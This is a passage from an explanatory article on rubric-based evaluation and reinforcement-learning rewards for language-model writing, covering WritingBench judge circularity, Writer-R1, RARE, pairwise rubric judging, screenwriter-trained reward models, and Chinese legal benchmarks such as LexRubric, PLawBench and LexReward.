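Wu and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between repeated samples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the two highest scores in the revised table, 7.91 with extended thinking and 7.85 without. The standard deviation was about 0.11 for each, so the test doesn't show which version is better. Claude had also written the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the critic, so a judge's bias towards its own writing may have raised both results. Claude may well have been the best writer in the comparison, but confirming this would require a judge from another developer.

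The revised critic was also trained on WritingBench's own tasks and criteria, with answers from about 40 models, including the ones it would later grade. Its agreement with Claude may therefore be higher on those tasks than on new ones. This matters less for ranking models on WritingBench than for using the critic on other writing.

### A small model near the top

Wu and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24,000 requests based on WritingBench's subdomains, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them all, according to the revised paper. The critic scored the answers, and the team kept the higher-scoring half within each subdomain. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on those 12,000 answers.

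In the March results, Qwen's score rose from 7.43 to 8.49, higher than every larger model except DeepSeek-R1, and Llama's rose from 6.35 to 8.49. The evaluation looks circular because the same critic selected the training data and graded the result. If the critic gives higher scores to answers with some superficial feature, such as confident headings or plentiful detail, it will select answers with that feature and later score the model higher for reproducing it.

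But a comparison in the March paper suggests the selection had little effect on the scores. The team also trained both models on all 24,000 answers.

| Training data | Qwen, WritingBench | Qwen, LongBench-Write | Llama, WritingBench | Llama, LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.43 | 4.39 | 6.35 | 3.12 |
| All 24,000 answers | 8.46 | 4.69 | 8.45 | 4.65 |
| The 12,000 selected by the critic | 8.49 | 4.70 | 8.49 | 4.65 |

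Qwen scored 8.46 without the critic selecting its data. The critic's selection added 0.03 points for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama, and almost nothing on LongBench-Write. Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek-R1, the model at the top of the table.

This also weakens Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the trained models prove the critic can identify good writing. Training on the half of the data the critic selected gave the same scores with less computation, but a random half might have done as well, and the March paper reports no such test.

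The grading has a more serious circularity. The small models learned to write like DeepSeek-R1, so a critic that scores DeepSeek-R1's style highly will also score a good imitation highly. The gains on LongBench-Write, which has its own scoring method, are evidence that the small models improved. They are weaker evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model became a better writer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 7.71. The March paper does not report any test in which human readers compared the trained models with the larger ones they outscored.

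In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and answers. Its score on WritingBench's literature and art tasks rose from 7.34 to 8.66, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of fiction, its score rose from 48.2 to 82.5, below DeepSeek-R1's 85.0. Both gains are large, but the two tests rank the models differently. WritingBench is poorly suited to ranking the best models when their scores differ by a tenth of a point.

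### Which WritingBench?

Published WritingBench scores can come from several procedures. The project's maintainers replaced the original set with the 1,000 tasks in April 2025, changed the scoring prompt and switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge. They still offer the critic as a cheaper alternative. X-PLUG multiplies scores by ten on its public leaderboard, so 7.7 appears as 77. The judge's settings add randomness, so the same answer can get a different score on a second run.

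The judge also differs in other versions of the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *WritingBench*, an open reimplementation, lets the user choose the judge, and CodeSOTA's *WritingBench*, a page on a site that tracks benchmark results, names Claude Sonnet 4. Even if a newer judge is better, its scores can't be compared with those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or the critic without checking that the judges use the scale in the same way. The change from the March version to the revision lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.85 points, far more than the gap between most neighbouring models, although the model had not improved or declined.

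Researchers still use the benchmark to test models trained with rubric rewards, as Tian, Xu and colleagues did in *RARE* (2026). Comparisons are most reliable when one team uses the same judge and tasks to grade the model before and after training.

### Automatic scores and the judgement of readers

Writing quality is partly a matter of taste, but the psychologist Amabile reported in 1982 that expert readers tend to agree when they rank stories and poems. Researchers could therefore, in principle, test an automatic score against a fairly stable expert ranking. The annotators in the WritingBench study had linguistic training, which helps in judging clarity and adherence to instructions. They were not chosen for expertise in the 100 subdomains, such as a novelist, lawyer or marketing director would have in their own field.

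Agreement on fiction alone has been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges tested without special training, matched human preferences on 73% of 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The labels came from ordinary readers rather than experts, and the judge did not use WritingBench's criteria, so the 73% doesn't contradict the 84%. Still, it suggests that an average over contracts, lesson plans and slogans may overstate how well a judge can choose between stories.

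People's preferences offer some support for scores of this kind in scriptwriting. Tian and colleagues graded video scripts on twelve fixed measures, partly based on WritingBench's approach to checking whether a text fulfils the request. Blind human comparisons supported the improvements these measures had shown. Here too, people were comparing models trained in different ways, so their preferences don't establish that the scores can rank two accomplished writers.

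For that purpose, comparing two texts directly may be more informative than scoring each on a scale of ten. Another story-writing benchmark originally used a panel of language models to score short stories from 0 to 10, and it had ranked 50 models by August 2025. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, which preserves those results and labels the benchmark "Flawed", says the benchmark has since switched to comparing pairs of stories. The new scores rate models relative to one another and can't be combined with the old ones.

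## Training models to write with rubric rewards

The small models in the WritingBench study improved by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for texts better than any it was given to imitate, but the developer then needs criteria for every training request. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China had a language model derive those criteria from the requests. They trained two openly available models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The larger Qwen3-32B wrote the training texts and rubrics and also served as the judge during training.

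### From a request to a rubric

The simplest method is to ask a model for a complete rubric in one step. Zhao and colleagues use three steps, in a procedure they call Inductive Rubric Generation. The name comes from a tradition in social research in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. Here the model infers criteria only from the request's purpose, genre, audience and constraints, without looking at examples of good writing.

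In the first step, Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 criteria and states what evidence a judge could look for in each. At least half the criteria must be specific to the request. In the second step, it merges overlapping criteria, such as "clarity" and "readability", and drops marginal ones until five to eight remain. In the third, it describes five to eight levels of performance for each criterion, each covering two consecutive scores. For an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant, whether it supports the conclusion and whether the text explains the connection.

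The reward is the sum of the scores divided by the sum of the maximum scores, so a criterion with a higher maximum counts for more. The maximum depends on the number of levels, which varies between criteria. For example, if a model wrote eight levels for a speech's argument and five for its tone, the argument might have a maximum of 16 and the tone a maximum of 10. Nobody chose these weights, but they can change which text gets the higher reward.

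| | Argument (of 16) | Tone (of 10) | Reward | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech A | 14 | 5 | 19/26 = 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Speech B | 8 | 9 | 17/26 = 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training would favour speech A, although speech B would win if both criteria counted equally.

Failed calls to the judge also add a little noise to the reward, because each one gives the text 0.4 whatever its quality. An excellent text could then score below its group's average, and training would make the model less likely to produce it.

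### Showing the policy its rubric

Rubrics as Rewards uses the rubric only to compute the reward. Writer-R1 also attaches it to the request, so the criteria are part of the policy's input. A small model called RubricGen-4B writes a rubric for each new request, so users don't have to supply one.

Zhao and colleagues expanded an existing set of 6,000 writing requests to 19,000. Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of about 15,000 requests, and the researchers trained the policy to imitate the answer that scored highest on the rubric. They used the remaining 4,000 or so for reinforcement learning, with eight answers per request. The algorithm, GSPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does but limits the size of each update for the whole text instead of token by token.

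The team used Qwen3-4B to test how much each stage contributed. These are WritingBench scores from the benchmark's critic model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation with one-step rubrics | 0.719 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning with one-step rubrics | 0.766 |
| Imitation with three-step rubrics | 0.816 |
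| Imitation and reinforcement learning with three-step rubrics | 0.863 |

The three-step rubrics led to scores 0.097 higher than the one-step rubrics, both before and after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence for the three-step procedure. Reinforcement learning added 0.047, about a quarter of the total gain. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning with a direct rating, so it can't show how much of that 0.047 gain depends on using a rubric.

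Reading a rubric before writing may also help the policy on WritingBench in particular, because the rubric may resemble the one used for scoring. A model generates WritingBench's criteria from each request, and they too describe performance in two-point levels. RubricGen-4B doesn't see those criteria, but its own probably assess many of the same qualities.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested such guidance without training the writer. They let existing models revise their drafts up to four times, using feedback based on a rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly, 0.838 with criteria curated by people, and 0.864 with RubricGen-4B's criteria. RubricGen-4B may have written better criteria than the people did, or its criteria may have been closer to the benchmark's. Either way, a ranking that compares Writer-R1 with models answering without a rubric partly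 measures the benefit of being prompted with one.

### Writer-R1's results under other judges

On WritingBench, the finished 4B model scored 0.863 and the 8B model scored 0.871. Both outscored Qwen3-32B (0.788), which generated all of their training texts, and the much larger Kimi-K2 (0.859). On HelloBench, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, the 4B model rose from 0.641 to 0.700 and the 8B model from 0.682 to 0.733. The 4B model's answers also became 23% longer, and the 8B model's 18% longer. However, the 4B model's score for summaries fell from 0.736 to 0.685.

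The training judge did not grade either benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also had four other models and four human experts grade WritingBench answers; the experts did not know which model had written each text. This table includes three of those models. LongWriter-Zero-32B is a larger model, trained with reinforcement learning to write long texts.

| Judge | Qwen3-4B | Writer-R1-4B | Qwen3-8B | Writer-R1-8B | LongWriter-Zero-32B |
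|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench critic | 0.681 | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.802 |
| Human experts | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.592 | 0.741 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.523 | 0.721 | 0.573 | 0.747 | 0.703 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.521 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.479 | 0.598 | 0.524 | 0.651 | 0.606 |

The experts' scores rose by 0.162 for the smaller model and 0.149 for the larger one, nearly as much as the critic's, so the policies probably learned more than how to raise the critic's scores. But the experts applied WritingBench's criteria and scoring scale, so their scores show that the texts met those criteria better, not necessarily that readers would prefer them.

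The evidence is weaker for fiction. The critic gave Writer-R1-8B 0.88 for literature and art, as high as in any other domain. The other three model judges in the table gave both Writer-R1 models their lowest scores in this domain. GLM-5.1, for example, gave the 8B model 0.556 for literature and 0.696 for education. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5.1 also scored the 4B model below LongWriter-Zero on literature, although the critic had ranked the 4B model higher.

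### RARE and criteria that everyone meets

Writer-R1 keeps the rubric for each training request fixed, so more of the criteria become easy as the policy improves. RARE, a method Tian and colleagues tested on video scripts, replaces a criterion once all eight sampled answers earn full marks on it.

In one example, all eight scripts contained everything the request asked for. A model then wrote a replacement criterion, that the ending should explain the earlier events. One script got full marks because its final reveal accounted for its clues. Another got zero because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

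Invented scores for four scripts show how changing one rubric criterion affects GRPO. The rubric starts with two criteria, pacing and required elements, each worth up to 2 points. The explained ending then replaces required elements as the second criterion.

| Script | Pacing | Required elements | Advantage before | Explained ending | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | +1.41 | 0 | +0.23 |
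| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1.15 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.23 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.61 |

Every script earns the same 2 points for the required elements, so deleting that criterion would leave every advantage in GRPO unchanged. After the replacement, script B has the highest advantage, whereas before it contributed nothing to the policy update.

A criterion that all eight scripts fail also cancels out, but RARE keeps it because the policy still has to learn to meet it. RARE replaces up to three criteria at a time and gives each new one the same maximum score as the one it replaces, so the weights don't change. The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria, and training can use those scores immediately.

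The policy may stop meeting a requirement once training no longer rewards it. Tian and colleagues tested this by sampling new scripts at the end of training and grading them on the criteria that RARE had removed. About 90% still earned full marks on those criteria. The rest missed at least one that every script had satisfied when RARE removed it.

The replacement criterion can describe a quality to add or a flaw to avoid, and describing flaws worked better. On the script test, the untrained policy scored 63.7 out of 100. Training with a fixed rubric for each request gave 72.0, while replacements that described qualities gave 74.0 and those that described flaws gave 75.8. A fixed rubric shared by all scripts of the same video type gave 72.8, so task-specific criteria had an advantage here only once they began to change.

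The human comparison is important because GPT-5.4 both wrote the rubrics and graded this test. Five computer science PhD students read 60 pairs of scripts, with three votes on each pair. They preferred the script from the changing rubric in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with nine undecided. The students were not screenwriters, but they compared whole scripts and did not have to follow the rubric's criteria.

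For more general writing, Tian and colleagues used 500 WritingBench tasks for training and another 500 for testing. GPT-4.1-mini judged the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the test answers from 1 to 10.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 |
| After training with fixed rubrics | 8.26 |
| After training with changing rubrics | 8.34 |

The order matches the script results, but the differences are tiny and come from a single training run for each method. No humans graded these answers. In the WritingBench study, repeated samples from one model had a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is larger than the 0.08 difference between fixed and changing rubrics here. The result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

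Writer-R1 gained far more, 1.8 points on the same ten-point scale, but it was also trained to imitate a larger model and given a rubric before writing. Its untrained policy had a much lower score, under a different judge, while RARE started from a version of Qwen3-4B that Claude already rated above 8, which left little room for improvement.

### Criteria for comparing two texts

All of these rewards require the judge to score each text on its own. Two good stories may each earn 8 out of 10 for originality, even if a reader who saw them together would find one much more original. The judge also has to use the scale consistently. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of scoring limits how well rubrics can separate open-ended answers, and they have the judge compare two answers instead.

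Their system, developed at Alibaba, begins with a fixed guideline for writing rubrics, which they call a meta-rubric. The judge first lists the important differences between the two answers, then writes weighted criteria suited to those differences. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). The final score is the weighted average of the verdicts. Suppose one wedding speech is much funnier than another (+2, weight 3), equally warm (0, weight 2) and slightly too long (−1, weight 1). It scores

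(3 × 2 + 2 × 0 − 1 × 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 5/6 = 0.83

Simple checks, for instance of a word limit, add or subtract a fixed amount.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight answers would take 28 comparisons, so the system picks one answer at random and compares the other seven with it. This saves computation but brings back part of the original problem, because GRPO-style training treats the scores as if they were on the same scale even when they come from different criteria. For example, one speech may beat the chosen answer on humour and another on structure.

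Jia and colleagues tested two ways of judging answers with Qwen3-235B: comparing a pair directly and scoring each answer separately. On a set of Chinese preference pairs labelled by people, the judge chose the preferred answer 82.3% of the time by comparison and 76.2% by separate scoring. When it was shown both answers but didn't list their differences first, its accuracy fell to 80.6%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that comparison still has a weakness, because a judge that is shown both answers may form a preference first and then write criteria that support it.

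They also trained a large in-house model with three different rewards, keeping everything else the same. Its average score on five public benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric scores and 71.3 with comparisons. These results support using comparisons as a reward, but they provide little evidence about the model's prose. About 70% of the improvement over the conventional reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests a model as a judge of creative writing. The score on EQ-Bench fell from 82.2 to 81.2. The scores also don't reflect the opinions of people who had read the model's writing.

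The method also takes a lot of computing power. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the answers did.

### A reward model that explains its preference

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses comparison without an explicit rubric. Its reward model reads a story's background and two possible continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then chooses the better continuation. No formula combines these qualities, so the model can give a brilliant twist more weight than some clumsy dialogue.

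Professional screenwriters had marked which story they preferred in more than 4,000 pairs, but had not given reasons. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain and judge each pair twice, once with the stories in each order. They kept the roughly 1,400 explanations for which both judgements matched the screenwriter's, and trained the reward model to imitate them. They then used GRPO to improve its choices on the other pairs and on pairs that several language models had labelled unanimously. The paper is inconsistent about the source of the labels, since its appendix describes the preference data as machine-annotated.

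During GRPO, the reward model received +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, regardless of the quality of its explanation. A plausible explanation may therefore not show why the model made its choice, and it could mislead a developer who uses it to find out what the reward model rewards.

The team tested the choices on 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters.

| Judge | Agreement with screenwriters |
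|---|---|
| Reward model with explanations, 32B | 68.3% |
| The same model before GRPO | 63.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Conventional reward model, 32B | 54.1% |

Even the best judge here was wrong on nearly a third of the pairs. Random choice would give 50%, and with 500 pairs, the conventional model's 54.1% is barely distinguishable from that.

The best judge was still useful as a reward. Li and colleagues used it to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's story to one from the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of cases, and preferred the earlier model's in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. An unreliable judge can produce such gains because its random errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias, such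 as favoring ornate language, would not cancel.

The trained model also beat a similarly trained version that used the conventional reward model, by 62.7%. This result is less impressive because the conventional reward model could hardly predict which stories screenwriters preferred. It supports using a more accurate reward, but it can't show that the written explanations caused the improvement.

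People judged the stories, so the evaluation did not rely on the reward model used to train the writing model. Li and colleagues caution that the reward model reflects the tastes of the annotators who trained it and may not suit readers from other cultures.

### Style and variety

A rubric can explicitly target style. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues built a large collection of rubrics partly for this purpose, with criteria written by people, models or both, according to Jia and colleagues. In Writer-R1's tests, the critic's score for following a requested style rose from 0.75 to 0.88 for the 4B model and from 0.78 to 0.90 for the 8B model.

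A model can follow a style without having a range of styles, and none of the scoring formulas above gives a text credit for differing from the others. If eight stories had the same plot and all met every criterion, each would get full marks. Once a policy reliably scores well with one kind of story, training on these scores does little to encourage other kinds.

Zhao and colleagues argue that their rubrics describe the properties a text should have and do not prescribe a model text, so different arguments, structures and wording can all succeed. Tian and colleagues make a similar case for criteria about flaws. For example, "The ending leaves the ghost unexplained" identifies a flaw but allows any explanation. Both designs permit variety but do not reward it, so the policy needs only one explanation that works.

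Scores for individual texts don't measure how much a model repeats itself across texts. RARE's script test includes distinctiveness among its twelve measures, and part of that measure is avoiding formulaic treatment. In 2D animation, scripts from the policy trained with a fixed shared rubric scored 99.4 out of 100 for distinctiveness. But GPT-5.4 graded each script separately, so using the same twist in many scripts could not affect the score.

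Jia and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. Entropy typically falls steadily during training on human preferences. With the Open Rubric System, it fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher level, which suggests that the policy had not collapsed into fixed phrases. The stories or arguments may still have been similar, because a model can tell the same story in many different words.

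Jia and colleagues also conclude from selected examples that their model writes with more emotion and takes clearer positions, while one trained with a conventional reward model sounds like a neutral assistant. Some readers may well prefer the more emotional, opinionated style, but if the model takes a bold stance in every reply, its tone is still uniform. Researchers could test for uniformity by sampling many answers to the same request before and after training and having readers compare the two sets for repeated plots, arguments and phrases.

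## Expert scoring points for legal questions, and rewards built from them

Experts can write firmer criteria for law than for fiction, because good answers to a legal question usually have to name the same rule and often reach the same result, while two good stories may have nothing in common. But the legal criteria are harder to add up into a score, because the parts of a legal answer depend on one another.

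### What makes legal answers hard to grade

A legal analysis establishes the facts, identifies the issue, states the rule, applies it to the facts and draws a conclusion. A mistake in an early step can make all the later ones wrong. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALEVOLVER*, give the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. In Chinese criminal law, whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A model that misses this point could quote the article on fraud correctly, discuss each element of the offence carefully and still be wrong about the charge.

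The right answer also depends on where and when the events happened. If a legislature amends an article, any criterion that cites the old version becomes wrong, and a claim that was sound last year may now be too late to bring. Someone has to keep a legal rubric up to date and state which country's law it assumes.

Competent lawyers can also disagree about the likely outcome of a case. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from someone whose admirer sent them money for months and is now suing to get it back as a loan. One criterion awards 6 points for predicting that the claim is unlikely to succeed in full, though the court may order part of the money returned. A lawyer could rate the admirer's chances higher without making a legal error, but would lose those points.

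### How experts built LexRubric

In June 2026, a team mainly from Tsinghua University released LexRubric, a benchmark of 649 legal tasks in Chinese with 12,337 criteria. The team chose 473 consultation tasks from more than 50,000 real user queries and rewrote the unclear ones. Legal experts wrote the other 176 tasks in the style of China's judicial examination. Consultation tasks have 22 criteria on average, and exam tasks have 10.

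For each task, experts wrote a reference answer and then a rubric, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. Several experts drafted criteria independently before the team merged them into one list. The work cost about $154,000, or roughly $12 per criterion in the final benchmark. A merged list can include criteria that one lawyer would have missed, but it doesn't show where the lawyers disagreed.

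The experts also agreed on eight general standards, much like HealthBench's consensus criteria. Seven closely match HealthBench's seven themes. For example, recognising a medical emergency becomes recognising an urgent legal deadline or procedure, and adapting advice to local health resources becomes adapting it to the jurisdiction. The eighth covers ethics and safety, such as refusing to help a user abuse court procedures.

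Chen and colleagues sort all criteria into six dimensions. Legal accuracy and reasoning together account for 66% of the criteria. The rest concern completeness, clarity, compliance with the task, and ethics and safety.

The team then tested each rubric on answers from three Qwen3 models of different sizes. If the larger models did not clearly outscore the smaller ones, an AI tool looked for defects in the rubric, and legal experts reviewed its proposed repairs. The team dropped tasks that still did not separate the models, which left 649 of the 872 annotated tasks. This procedure catches vague criteria. But it depends on larger models giving better legal answers, so it may also remove sound tasks on which a small model did well or all three made the same mistake.

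### Three creditors and one car

One LexRubric question concerns a car that secures three debts. The owner first mortgaged the car to one creditor, who registered the mortgage, and then handed the car to a second creditor as a pledge. Later a repairer worked on the car and kept it because nobody paid the bill, which gave the repairer a right called a lien. The owner asks who gets paid first when the car is sold.

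The model correctly answered that the repairer comes first, then the mortgage creditor, then the pledge creditor. The judge applied nine criteria to its answer.

| Criterion | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cites Article 456 of the Civil Code and states that a lien outranks an earlier mortgage or pledge | No | 0 |
| States that a lien arises by law and outranks earlier rights created by agreement | Yes | +8 |
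| Cites Article 415 and states that registration or delivery dates decide between a mortgage and a pledge | No | 0 |
| Cites Articles 403 and 429 and identifies when each of these two rights is established | No | 0 |
| States that the registered mortgage came before the pledge and therefore has priority | Yes | +8 |
| Gives the full order: lien, mortgage, pledge | Yes | +10 |
| Puts the lien below the other rights or reverses the order (a fault) | No | 0 |
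| Presents the conclusion, legal basis and application in a clear structure | No | 0 |
| Advises checking the real priority against registration and other records | No | 0 |

The answer earned 26 points. Its score can't be calculated as HealthBench does, by dividing by the total of the positive points, because the published example omits the points available for the criteria the answer missed.

The answer gave no article numbers, so it failed all three criteria that cite articles. It probably also failed the structure criterion for the same reason, since that criterion requires a legal basis. A lawyer would need the citations to check the answer, so a penalty is reasonable. But the car's owner would have received correct advice with a correct explanation.

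The first criterion also breaks one of LexRubric's rules. Chen and colleagues told the experts to test one requirement per criterion and not to combine citing a provision with applying it. The answer stated that a lien outranks a mortgage, but it earned nothing for this under the first criterion because it left out the article number. It earned 8 points for nearly the same statement under the second. The judge's instructions allow for such combinations by requiring every part of a criterion to be met.

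### LexRubric's judge and scores

Qwen3.6-27B judged the answers. To test it, three legal experts graded answers from six models to 50 of the tasks. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589.

HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another nearly as often, but their kappa was only about 0.36 because they marked most criteria as met, which made agreement by chance more likely. LexRubric's figures imply a lower chance agreement of about 50%.

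Even so, the judge and an expert would differ on four or five of the 22 criteria in a typical consultation task. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the three experts agreed with one another, so it is unclear whether a human grader would do better.

The test is more reliable for comparing models than for scoring a single answer. The judge ranked 90% of the pairs among the six models in the same order as the experts. Replacing it with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5 changed the order of at most 1.3% of the pairs among all 18 models, though many of the pairs were easy to order because four of the 18 models scored below 20%. The scores also changed with the judge. Kimi K2.6 received 75.2% from the main judge and 67.8% when it judged its own answers.

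These are the main judge's scores for six of the 18 models, in percent.

| Model | All tasks | Consultation | Exam | Legal accuracy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.2 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 68.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 75.1 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 66.7 | 60.6 | 72.2 |
| LegalOne-8B | 65.1 | 62.9 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 37.8 | 63.9 |
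| Saul-7B-Instruct | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The team acknowledges that the top two models are statistically tied. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained for Chinese law, outscored several much larger general models. Some of LexRubric's creators also developed LegalOne, so an independent test would be useful.

Most strong models did better on exam questions than on consultations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the longer, messier accounts that real users give. But all 14 Chinese models scored higher on exam questions, while the four from elsewhere (Claude, GPT-5.2 and two Saul models) scored higher on consultations. Exam questions may simply depend more on detailed knowledge of Chinese law. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation, since it scores much higher on reasoning than on stating the law.

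The team also examined 117 hard tasks, on which no model scored 75% or more. The best model, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, scored 51.3% on them. Some of this drop is automatic, because the team chose the tasks for their low scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked twelfth overall but first on the hard exam questions. The published averages imply there were only about 14 of these, too few to support the team's view that the result is a sign of a particular strength.

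### PLawBench and the missing facts

In a real consultation, the client rarely gives all the facts. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, released in January by a team mainly from Alibaba. It has 850 questions in Chinese and about 12,500 criteria, and covers consultation, case analysis and drafting legal documents.

The consultation questions are deliberately vague, emotional or incomplete. A user may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts don't amount to criminal fraud, or may hide something unfavourable. Each criterion rewards the model for asking about a decisive fact that the user has left out, so a model that confidently answers the question as written would score badly. LexRubric also has a general standard for asking about missing information, but most of its criteria concern the substance of the answer.

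In case analysis, the facts are mostly clear and the hard part is applying the law. The rubric scores the statutes, the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion separately. Some questions test time limits for bringing a claim. The drafting tasks require the model to turn a dispute into a formal document with properly framed claims.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the value of a rubric with a case about a couple who divorced on paper, partly to qualify to buy a home, but went on living together. The two then disputed how to divide a lottery prize. One model's answer received 76.5 out of 80 from a judge without a rubric, and 49 when the rubric was used.

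| Part | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| Facts | 10 | 20 |
| Reasoning | 24 | 30 |
| Statutes | 5 | 20 |

The judge without a rubric seems to have favored an answer that reached the right result with weak legal support. A single example, chosen by the benchmark's creators, can't show how often this happens. But it does show that adding up scores for separate parts also has limits, because the answer got full points for its conclusion with only a quarter of the points for statutes.

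Shi and colleagues tested ten leading models and report that none did well. Chen and colleagues object that many of PLawBench's criteria combine several requirements, which makes them harder for a judge to apply. LexRubric does not entirely avoid this problem, as the car example shows.

### The legal half of PRBench

PRBench, which Scale AI released in November 2025, has 500 legal tasks in English. Its tasks are professional questions, whereas LexRubric also includes questions from ordinary users. In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues found that models often reached their conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning, which a test of only the final answers would miss. The lottery example shows the same weakness on a question of Chinese law.

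The two Chinese teams judge PRBench's design differently. Shi and colleagues consider its scoring framework too general for legal reasoning. Chen and colleagues see a shared framework as an advantage because it allows comparisons between different kinds of task, and they adopted one themselves. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a criterion can be specific to one case and still belong to a general category such as accuracy, as in both PRBench and LexRubric.

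The agreement between PRBench's experts, also a kappa of 0.589, measures whether they interpret the finished criteria the same way. It does not show whether a second lawyer would have written the same criteria or given them the same weights. The overlap between LexRubric's independent drafts could show this, but the team did not publish it.

### LexReward: from a taxonomy to a reward model

Expert criteria for each question are expensive, which limits their use in training. In *LEXREWARD*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead worked with legal experts on a general taxonomy of good legal writing and turned it into fixed scoring rules for Chinese law. The experts drew on their own knowledge and a review of the errors models make. The taxonomy has three dimensions, each scored differently.

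*Style* covers the wording. A program compares an answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five features, including legal vocabulary, sentence length and the frequency of conjunctions. It measures the difference on each feature, adjusts for scale and averages the five results. A smaller average difference gives a higher reward.

The *Element* reward covers content. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 1 on its treatment of the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision, and the reward is the average of these ratings. For statutes, a vague phrase such as "according to relevant law" scores very low, naming the law and the article scores high, and also stating what the article provides scores highest. The grading model has no reference answer, so detecting a precise but wrong citation depends on its own legal knowledge.

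*Chain* checks whether the reasoning steps are in a logical order, complete, correct and free of repetition. A program does this when the task prescribes the steps, and a language model does it otherwise.

The style measure suits drafting judgments much better than advising the public. Sentences in the real judgments average 65 characters, so a model that answered a tenant in short, plain sentences would lose reward. LexRubric, by contrast, has a standard for adapting the language to lay users.

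The scores could serve directly as rewards, but they often tie, and tied answers give the policy no training signal under GRPO. Cai and colleagues therefore used the scores to create preference data. Five models answered each question, and the team paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, including some pairs close in quality and others far apart. They then used the Bradley–Terry method to train a reward model, LexRM, for each dimension. LexRM gives an answer a continuous score and doesn't need a reference answer.

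Because LexRM returns only a number, a developer can no longer see which part of the taxonomy lowered an answer's score, as they could with the original score. Like any reward model trained on preferences, LexRM may also learn accidental features of the preferred answers.

Cai and colleagues first used the scores to choose the best of the five models' answers. On the test for Element, the models averaged 49.6. Choosing by the rubric raised the result to 60.3, and choosing by LexRM raised it to 66.3. Skywork, a general reward model of the same size, reached 68.0. On the test for Chain, LexRM scored 50.5 and Skywork 50.2. LexRM needed far less training data than Skywork, but these results don't show that a reward model needs a legal taxonomy to recognise good legal answers.

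The team then trained Qwen3-8B separately for each dimension, so each score below the first row of this table comes from a different model. The first row shows the untrained model.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 5.21 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitation of the highest-scoring answers | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
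| Imitation, then GRPO with a reward for matching the reference | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
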